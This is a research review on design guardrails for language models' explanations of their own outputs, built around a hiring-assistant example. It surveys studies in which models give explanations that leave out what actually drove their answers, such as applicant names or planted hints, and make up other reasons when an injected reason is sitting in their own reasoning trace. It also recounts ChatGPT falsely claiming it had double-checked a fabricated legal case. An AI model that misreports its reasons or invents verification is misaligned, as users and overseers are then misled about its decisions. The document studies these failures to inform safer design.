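# Design guardrails for language models that explain themselves: disclaimers, refusals and interface choices

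## What is a model doing when it explains itself, and what are guardrails for?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it so that its continuations are useful answers in a conversation. Companies use these models in products that answer questions, write software, screen job applications and carry out tasks on a user's computer. When one of these products gives a surprising answer, people tend to ask it why, and it nearly always replies, in fluent prose and often in the first person.

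A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. In explainable AI, a field older than today's chatbots, "explanation" has usually meant something else. LIME, one of the field's standard methods, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and uses the results to estimate which parts of the input mattered. The estimate can be wrong, but it is based on measurements of the model. A self-explanation is more text generated by the model, and users have no easy way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

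In the AI industry, "guardrails" mostly refers to filters against violent or sexual content. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) proposed extending the term to explanations. This report uses it only in that sense, to mean any design measure intended to stop users from taking an explanation for more than it is.

### What the recruiter may see

Suppose an employer uses a hiring assistant built on a language model to sort applications for an IT job. A recruiter gives it the job advertisement and two résumés, and it ranks candidate A below candidate B. When she asks why, it replies that A has less experience. She checks the résumés and finds that A has four years of relevant work and B has seven, so the reply is accurate about their experience.

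The recruiter has read a post-hoc explanation, meaning one written after the answer it explains. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From all the text so far, it computes a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token xₜ that could come next. The software around it uses these probabilities to pick one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model generated the ranking this way, starting from the advertisement and the résumés. When the recruiter asks her question, the same process runs again on text that now also includes the ranking and the question.

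Sarkar therefore describes the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The model does not look up how the ranking arose. He adds that this is still true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. The request for an explanation may well change the answer, because it is part of the input, but the explanation is still the same sort of text as the rest of the output.

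He also draws a stronger conclusion, that if the model has no access to information about its own prediction process, its explanation cannot reflect that process. This depends on a condition that may not hold. In the transformer design that most current language models use, the calculation for each new token draws on intermediate results from earlier positions in the text, so some results of the computation behind the ranking are still available when the model writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether the explanation uses them.

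The product might instead show the recruiter a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. The same token-by-token loop produces the trace, but the trace comes before the ranking and becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the ranking. A trace is therefore more likely than a post-hoc explanation to describe what happened, though it is still not a transcript of the computation. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that a trace may be necessary for solving a task and yet leave out information that the model used.

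Many users never see a full trace. Instead, the product shows them a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the trace written by a language model, possibly a different one from the model that did the ranking. Content can therefore go missing at two points, between the computation and the trace and between the trace and the summary. If the trace mentioned a gap in A's employment and the summary left it out, the recruiter would have no way to know.

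A record of actions is different because it need not come from a language model. When the assistant opens a file, queries a database or sends an e-mail, the ordinary software that carries out the request can log its time and exact content. The recruiter's log might show that the assistant opened B's online portfolio and never opened A's. Such a log is good evidence of what happened but contains no reasons. It can still refute a self-explanation, such as a reply that mentions a comparison of both portfolios.

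### True of the candidate, false of the ranking

Now suppose the recruiter resubmits the two résumés, changing only A's name, and the model ranks A first. She repeats this many times with each name to rule out chance, and the pattern holds. A still has four years of experience and B still has seven. The model's reply, "A has less experience", is true, and experience may have played some part in the original ranking. But the reply explains that ranking poorly because it leaves out A's name, and changing the name was enough to reverse the order.

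Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually influenced the model's output, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers to make self-explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A recruiter without a technical background is in the layperson's position when the hiring assistant writes about network administration.

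The name swap is close to an experiment that Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran on several commercial models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. The prompt described an IT opening at Meta with over 200 applicants and 20 interview places. The model gave an interview to Tamika Williams but not to Todd Baker. In both cases, its reasoning listed the same long IT career, the same engineering degree and the same worry about a background in government and the military. It then called Williams's core skills transferable, but gave Baker's government background and dated résumé format as reasons to doubt that he belonged in the top tier. A manager who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

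One pair proves little, since models usually pick their tokens partly at random and a borderline résumé can go either way, so the evidence comes from the totals. In this setting, the model recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black candidates than for white ones, and for female candidates than for male ones. The decision flipped on 63 résumés. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning in those cases and found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

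The example should not assume the direction of that gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models with 24,024 paired job postings for each, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed from one generation of models to another. Which name helps candidate A therefore depends on the model the employer uses.

The missing factor can also be something other than race or gender. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for factors that shift a model's decisions but seldom appear among its stated reasons. It makes two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. The search flags a factor if the changes lean significantly one way and the model cites the factor in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. One factor it flagged for QwQ-32B, a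 reasoning model from Alibaba, was the ability to speak Spanish.

In their example, a candidate for an IT role at Meta was first rejected, and the stated reason was that she lacked direct IT experience and technical certifications. She passed when Spanish was added to the same résumé, although the role did not require a second language. The text for the successful version listed bilingualism among her strengths. But the stated reason for the rejection applied equally to both versions, so it cannot by itself explain why only one failed.

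The effects in the hiring test were small, though, at about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the models cited many other factors that moved their decisions, such as how near the candidate lived. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so an unmentioned factor may be a good reason for a decision. Omitting it makes the explanation incomplete, but doesn't show that the decision was unjust or that the model was concealing anything.

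### Three questions inside one "why"

The recruiter's question can mean several things, and the single reply she gets seems to answer all of them. She may want to know whether B really is the stronger candidate. She may want to know whether the justification is sound, which depends on whether A has less experience and whether experience matters for this job. Or she may be asking what made the model rank A lower.

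Each of these needs a different check. She might test whether B is the stronger candidate in an interview, though perhaps she can only settle it a year after the hire. She can check the justification against the two résumés and the advertisement in a few minutes. To find out what influenced the model's output, somebody has to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, as in the name swap, or examine its internal workings, because rereading the explanation does not help with that.

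The answers also differ in practice. B may be the better candidate, and A's shorter experience may be a sound reason to prefer B, even though the model actually responded to a name. The reverse can happen too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a wrong answer may come with an explanation that faithfully reflects how the model reached it. If the assistant misread a date on A's résumé, counted one year of experience instead of four, and gave one year as its reason, its explanation is faithful even though the justification is false. That explanation would help the recruiter more than a smoother one, because she could use it to find the error.

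The question about causes matters more for some uses than for others. Sarkar argues that people mostly need explanations to help them decide whether an output is correct and, if not, how to fix it. In his example, users of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas benefit far more from an account of what the formula does than from an account of the model's mechanism. This seems right for spreadsheets but applies less well to hiring. An employer needs to know whether applicants' names affect the ranking, and cannot learn this from justifications of individual decisions, even sound ones.

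In a 2023 case, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT to find precedents. Six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was a real case, the reply was yes. He then asked for the source. The next reply, reproduced in an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, contained an apology for the confusion and the statement that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the decision later confirmed that it was not authentic.

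Sarkar describes this as a failed attempt at verification, but the court record is less clear. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the ruling that imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, observed that Schwartz had given conflicting accounts. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked the question before submitting the cases to the court. His June declaration said that he asked it after the court had demanded an explanation, when he already suspected the truth. On either account, the reassurance was more generated text, with the invented case now part of the input. A record of actions would have been more useful to him because it would have shown whether the "double-checking" involved any database lookup.

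### Four families of guardrail

Designers can use four kinds of guardrails to keep users from reading too much into a model's explanation of itself. A single product can combine them.

A disclaimer is a statement to the user about the limits of an answer or explanation. The hiring assistant could leave its reply about A's experience unchanged and display a line below it such as "This explanation may not reflect what produced the ranking."

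In a refusal, the model declines to answer part of the question. If a user asked why it ranked A below B, the assistant would reply that it cannot give a reliable account of what led to its ranking, and would offer to compare both résumés with the job requirements. Sarkar proposes a notice that the model cannot explain its behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer. This combines a disclaimer with a similar refusal.

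A constrained format limits an explanation to certain kinds of statement. The employer could require the assistant to support every reason it gives by quoting a line from the résumé next to the relevant requirement in the advertisement, so that the recruiter can look up both. Sarkar points to two related ideas: links to web sources that the user can follow, and "grounded utterances", which are descriptions of an output that a separate, deterministic program writes. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend fixed output templates and a verification step for products in which a language model restates the results of a technical explanation method in everyday words.

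Interface choices concern when and how an explanation appears, and what the user has to do before or after reading it. For instance, the hiring assistant could hold back its ranking and reasons until the recruiter has entered her own ranking.

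## How accurate are models' accounts of their own behaviour?

A disclaimer such as "This explanation may not reflect what produced the ranking" is safe because it is vague. A recruiter who reads it still does not know whether such explanations are wrong 1% or 90% of the time, or whether some parts are more reliable than others. Sarkar's proposed notice, that the model cannot explain its behaviour, is a much stronger claim. Whether it is true depends on what language models can report about themselves, which researchers disagree about.

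### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar builds his argument on the point that an explanation is one more run of the model. Call the answer O and the explanation E. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. E comes from another run of the language model.
2. That run has no access to information about the process that produced O, such as the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input).
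3. A text cannot report a process if whatever generated the text had no access to information about that process.
4. Therefore E cannot report how the model arrived at O.

Sarkar calls statements like E "exoplanations" because they are exogenous to the outputs they seem to explain. An exoplanation may be true or false, and it often sounds insightful. On his account, it is another output, no more informed by the model's inner workings than the answer was.

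The description of E as another run of the model is correct, but the claim about access is less secure. Sarkar first presents it as a hypothetical, then treats it as settled for current systems, citing experiments in which models misdescribed their own outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat his reasoning but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

The third premise has a gap too, because a statement can be right without any special access. A model trained on many articles about biased hiring software might say that applicants' names affect its rankings, and it could be right in the way a well-informed outsider could be. The recruiter needs an accurate explanation, whatever its source. Access matters to her indirectly, because an explanation based on general knowledge will tend to fail when the model behaves in a way no outsider would expect, which is when she most needs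 it.

### Do models have access to their own states?

The opposing view is known as the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, defines it roughly as the claim that a model has an advantage in interpreting itself because, with suitable prompting, it can draw on internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

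*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test. The experimenters find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, add it to the model's activations while the model processes unrelated text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. In a related paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the experimenters tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and that half the trials will contain one, then ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The concept does not appear in the prompt, so a model that names it correctly more often than chance must be drawing on its activations.

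Some models did name the injected concept, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. The paper concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but calls this capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the question was worded plainly, an injection raised the probability of the reply "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, a difference too small for a user to notice.

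A correct "yes" may show only that the model noticed something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that if every trial is either normal or injected, a model can score well this way without distinguishing a change to its activations from any other oddity. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations directly. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) frequently labelled these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

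Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that used only the initial numerical representations of the input words did as well as the models or better, which weakens the case that the models' success was evidence of introspection. When the labels corresponded to an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the models' accuracy fell almost to what always guessing the more common label would achieve.

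They require evidence that a model represents its own states as states, so an alarm that simply goes off when some internal value passes a threshold would not count as introspection. A reliable alarm would still be useful to a recruiter, so designers don't need to settle that question before adding a warning label. The confusion between injections and suggestive prompts is more worrying for the recruiter. If it carries over to ordinary explanations, a model could answer "yes" to a leading question such as "Was it the gap in her employment?" whether or not the gap had any effect.

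A model's report can also depend on an internal state and still be false. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered six models' internal representations of a request for a haiku to point to a different topic, then had the models quote the request word for word. The alteration showed up in the quotations of all six.

So models probably have some access to their internal states. But the access these experiments detected is patchy and concerns planted concepts. None of the experiments asked a model why it preferred one candidate to another.

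### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence on explanations of decisions comes from a simpler kind of experiment, which needs no view of the model's internals. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They ask again with a hint added that points to a different option, usually a wrong one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model now picks C, they conclude that the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. The result is a disclosure rate:

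disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the explanation mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

Questions on which the hint had no effect drop out, because there was no influence to report.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern of position. These features shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them. Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces routinely, and it was reasonable to hope that these traces would mention such influences more often.

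In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six forms of hint, some innocent and some resembling stolen answer keys. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of the study published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the hint appeared in the trace in 25 percent of relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. It also notes that the task was easier than many real ones. A model could copy the hinted answer without needing to work through the hint in its trace.

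A warning label should not present those two percentages as constants. Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with similar hints, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found a disclosure rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure. He suggests three reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and he used a broader definition of a mention. Rates across the twelve models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

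How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of the cases where it influenced their answer, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5 percent. The language model that Young used as his main judge put the figure for the professor's opinion at 53.9 percent. His alternative method, which searched for keywords before consulting a panel of judges, put it at 97.3 percent on the same traces. The main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas a keyword match needs only a mention. The two methods could therefore classify a trace differently if it mentions the professor but presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

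Young also compared the traces with the answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of traces and 28.6 percent of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He interprets this as suppression, but the prompt only asked the models to select an option, and a short multiple-choice answer leaves little room to explain what influenced it. The gap still matters for products that hide the trace, since their users would see very little of what it contained.

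*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises a deeper objection to the hint test, arguing that it confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters, so a trace that omits the hint may still describe other steps that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava applied two further tests to traces that had failed the hint test. One replaced the trace with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. The other altered the model's parameters so that it "unlearned" a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the failed traces passed one of these tests.

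They also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma 3 model and the professor hint, the chance approached 90 percent with sixteen traces. If all questions were alike, a mention in only about 13 percent of individual traces would produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more traces made little difference.

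Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the recruiter reads one explanation, not sixteen. If it leaves out the applicant's name, she won't learn from it that the name reversed the ranking, even if it is accurate about other factors.

### When the reason is already in the trace

A hint in the prompt might influence a model without passing through its reasoning trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by writing the reason into the trace themselves, a procedure they call Thought Injection.

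Researchers asked a model for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99 percent of normal replies. They then inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein at the start of the model's reasoning, worded as the model's own thought, and let the model continue. In the "plausible" version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In the "extreme" version, it was that he was human and the writer hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why it had left Einstein out. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

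| Model | Expected item still listed (extreme / plausible) | Injected reason disclosed (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The injected sentences changed the lists, so the trace did affect these models' output. But the models' explanations afterwards usually gave some other reason, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields. The recruiter might therefore get a more accurate account of a ranking from the trace than from asking the assistant about it afterwards.

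The exact rates should be treated with caution. Hao and colleagues report disclosure over all 100 samples for each question, apparently including those where the expected item survived. Those samples had no omission to explain, so including them would lower the rate, most of all for DeepSeek-R1. Much also depends on whether the trace is still in the input when the follow-up question arrives, because some chat software deletes earlier traces between turns. One reply in the study referred to an instruction in a private "think" section, so the trace was available at least some of the time. If a product deletes the trace, the model has to explain its answer without the text that shaped it, and Sarkar's premise about access is much closer to true.

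Hao and colleagues describe the pattern as concealment. In the smallest model, they found that activations during the false explanations aligned with a direction associated with sycophancy (a tendency to please the user). The highest correlation for any question was 0.56. The alignment is consistent with a model producing socially acceptable text, but it is weak evidence of an attempt to deceive. The large difference between plausible and extreme reasons in Qwen3-235B also suggests that training against hateful language accounts for part of the result.

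### What would have changed the answer?

The recruiter could ask how much more experience candidate A would have needed to come first, instead of asking for reasons. The reply would be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input that, according to the model, would have produced a different output. Unlike most stated reasons, it is a definite prediction about the model's behaviour.

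Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such predictions on seven models, using problems small enough to test every possible case. In one, the model judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected its answers for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where those answers changed from "no" to "yes". They asked the model to alter a given case so that its own answer would change, then had it judge the altered case in a new conversation.

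When the prompt asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models succeeded about 97 percent of the time on the income task, but often by making huge changes. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house with the maximum number of rooms and floors in 46 percent of cases. Such a change would flip almost anyone's judgement, so users learn little from it about the point at which the model's answer changes. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate on the income task fell to about 36 percent, because the changes were usually too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

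Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the models' failures. The line between "no" and "yes" stayed fairly stable when they reworded the question, and the stronger models could calculate the distance between two cases almost perfectly. A more likely cause appeared in 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, in which the model treated the classifier as an external system and never considered what its own answer would be. Explicitly instructing models to predict their own answers raised success on the house-price task only from 21 to 23 percent.

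These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the tasks had only two to four features, and a résumé has dozens. If the hiring assistant's answer is that two more years of experience would have put A first, the recruiter should treat that number as a guess until somebody reruns the ranking with the altered résumé.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A model that fails to locate an exact boundary can still give useful information about what lies on either side of it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of self-explanations. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

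One study turned records from seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, income and employees likely to leave their jobs, into yes-or-no questions. Each of 18 models answered questions and explained its answers. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer for a similar record that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of records and five predictors.

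Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent of the time with them. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate.

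All 18 models had positive scores overall, from 11 to 37 percent. Raw accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The scores varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 percent on diabetes and only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove, caused some of the remaining errors but not most of them.

The researchers swapped each explanation for one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning trace, showed the smallest advantage, though still clearly above zero. This counts against Sarkar's claim that self-explanations hold no privileged position. But the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of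 the benefit, so a competent model that sees only the question and the answer can supply most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation.

The study also found that explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess in about 6 to 9 percent of cases for the commercial models it listed, and in up to 15 percent for the smallest open ones. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its stated principle was to avoid active measures. But when the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

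In the income task, such misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. This is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's finding that hiring explanations left out race and gender, because a feature can have a small effect that explanations never mention without making the average prediction much worse.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* itself reports an average-case result. It tested yes-or-no questions about tidy records, where the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and the models used as predictors were not the strongest available. It also doesn't establish whether human readers would gain as much from the explanations. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations contain no information about the model.

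The study also responds to a practical problem. Newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to measure disclosure. Anthropic wrote in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". An employer that built a hiring assistant on that model would have found no tested accuracy rate for its explanations in the card to include in a warning.

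### Can training make self-explanations more accurate?

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text accurately and giving useful answers, but not for predicting its own behaviour in other conversations. Several groups have therefore trained models directly to predict their own behaviour.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers gave models extra training (fine-tuning) to describe their internal features and predict the effects of changes to their activations or inputs. The models learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Models often lacked this ability before the extra training, so we can infer little from specially trained models about the assistant an employer buys off the shelf.

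Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied naturally occurring behaviour. Their system looks for odd replies to ordinary prompts, edits the prompts and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

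Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source and planted hints they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. The researchers do not claim that the improvement comes from introspection, since a model could instead have learned general rules about how models like it behave.

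In the same study, three tools that read a model's activations did not help another model predict the effects of edits any better than the conversation alone did. This is a reason for caution about replacing self-explanations with technical ones. A tool can have a real connection to the mechanism, as Sarkar requires of a true explanation, and still not show its user what caused a particular answer.

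### What a truthful warning would have to say

The hiring assistant cannot safely say "This is how I decided", because models have left out planted causes in a large share of tests. In Thought Injection, they often gave a different reason even though the actual one was in their own reasoning. "I cannot know why I ranked A lower" may also be false, because self-explanations carry some information about how a model decides, a little more than an outsider's explanation does, and a model that can still read its trace may find a relevant reason there. If the model generates this denial itself, the denial is also a self-description and needs evidence.

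A better warning would distinguish between the kinds of claim in an explanation. The recruiter can check "A has four years of experience" against the résumé, but not "experience counted against A", which is a claim about the model. An explanation that doesn't mention A's name is very weak evidence that the name had no effect. "Two more years would have put A first" is a type of claim that models have often got wrong in tests.

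For an untested product, the employer could truthfully write: "The reasons below may be incomplete or wrong about what affected this ranking. A factor they do not mention may still have mattered." A more specific statement, such as a percentage, would require tests of the same model on the same kind of decision, repeated when the supplier updates the model. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39 percent in one test and 74.8 percent in another, although only the hints, the judge and perhaps the version of the model differed.

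## How can one tell whether a guardrail works?

Suppose the employer displays that warning above the assistant's reasons, and recruiters' average rating of their trust in the assistant falls from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The warning has not helped them if they now doubt the assistant's right answers as much as its wrong ones.

Researchers count two kinds of error: over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people avoid both. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A recruiter who rejects every answer from an assistant never over-relies on it, but she doesn't meet this definition because she also rejects the correct answers.

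### Caution and discrimination

An invented example shows how to distinguish general caution from discrimination, the researchers' term for the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant judges whether each of 200 job applicants meets the minimum requirements in the advertisement. The employer has checked every case by hand and found 100 of the assistant's answers right and 100 wrong. Recruiters read each answer with its reasons, then accept or reject it.

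One group sees no warning, a second sees the same warning on every answer, and a third sees an informative cue, which is a mark that appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. For example, the mark might appear when the assistant quotes a line that is not in the résumé.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0.59 |
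| Blanket warning | 65 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 61.5% | 0.59 |
| Informative cue | 80 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 69% | 1.04 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The measure, pronounced "d-prime", is:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

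The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84, and shares under one half give negative values. d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 without a warning, 0.39 − (−0.20) = 0.59 with the blanket warning, and 0.84 − (−0.20) = 1.04 with the cue.

In the theory, each answer gives the reader some impression of being right, and she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. These impressions form two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and when it is zero the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The blanket warning made recruiters demand a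 stronger impression before accepting any answer but left the curves where they were, while the cue moved the curves further apart.

A separate measure, the response bias c, describes how readily people accept answers in general. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, so a negative c means people lean towards accepting answers. The blanket warning moved c from −0.55 to −0.09, close to neutral. Because half the answers were wrong, this extra caution happened to raise the proportion of correct judgements slightly.

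The blanket warning would do harm with a better assistant. If 90 percent of the answers were right and recruiters accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the warning would cut their correct judgements from 76 percent to 64.3 percent. Recruiters who accepted everything would be correct 90 percent of the time. The proportion of correct judgements alone therefore cannot show whether a warning helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, and a warning that suits an unreliable assistant may no longer be suitable once the assistant improves.

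Some published measures have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented example, the blanket warning lowers this share from 43 to 39 percent. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. The warning raises this ratio from 1.33 to 1.55. Both measures improve, although the recruiters are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

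The d′ measure has limits too. It assumes that the two curves are equally wide, and if they are not, d′ can change when only a person's caution changes. It also cannot be calculated when someone accepts all or none of the answers in a group, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common fix, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), is to move the count half a case away from the extreme, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5. Small samples also make d′ unreliable. With 200 independent judgements in each condition, a gap as large as the one between 0.59 and 1.04 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Readers can check for these problems if a study reports the two acceptance rates separately.

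### Answering twice

People can accept an answer without relying on it. A recruiter who has already decided that an applicant qualifies will accept the assistant's "yes" whatever reasons it gives. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement alone does not show whether an AI's advice persuaded someone or matched what they already thought.

Most experiments deal with the problem by having people answer twice. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this two-stage design. The informative cases are those where the participant's first answer differs from the advice, because only there does she have to choose between them. For a yes-or-no question there are four possible outcomes:

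| First answer | Advice | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Appropriate reliance on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |

From these outcomes, researchers calculate how often people switch when they should and how often they keep their first answer when they should. The first answers also show how much people could have improved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best decisions anyone could make by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's.

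Studies differ in what they count as over-reliance. In some cases, a participant gives a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it. Ten of the studies in the review use an approach that counts this as over-reliance, while another ten use one that excludes it because the participant did not change her mind. Over-reliance rates from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

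Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements about skin lesions, online reviews, suspected deepfakes and similar material. They estimate that people whom the AI contradicted adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people could only weakly tell good advice from bad.

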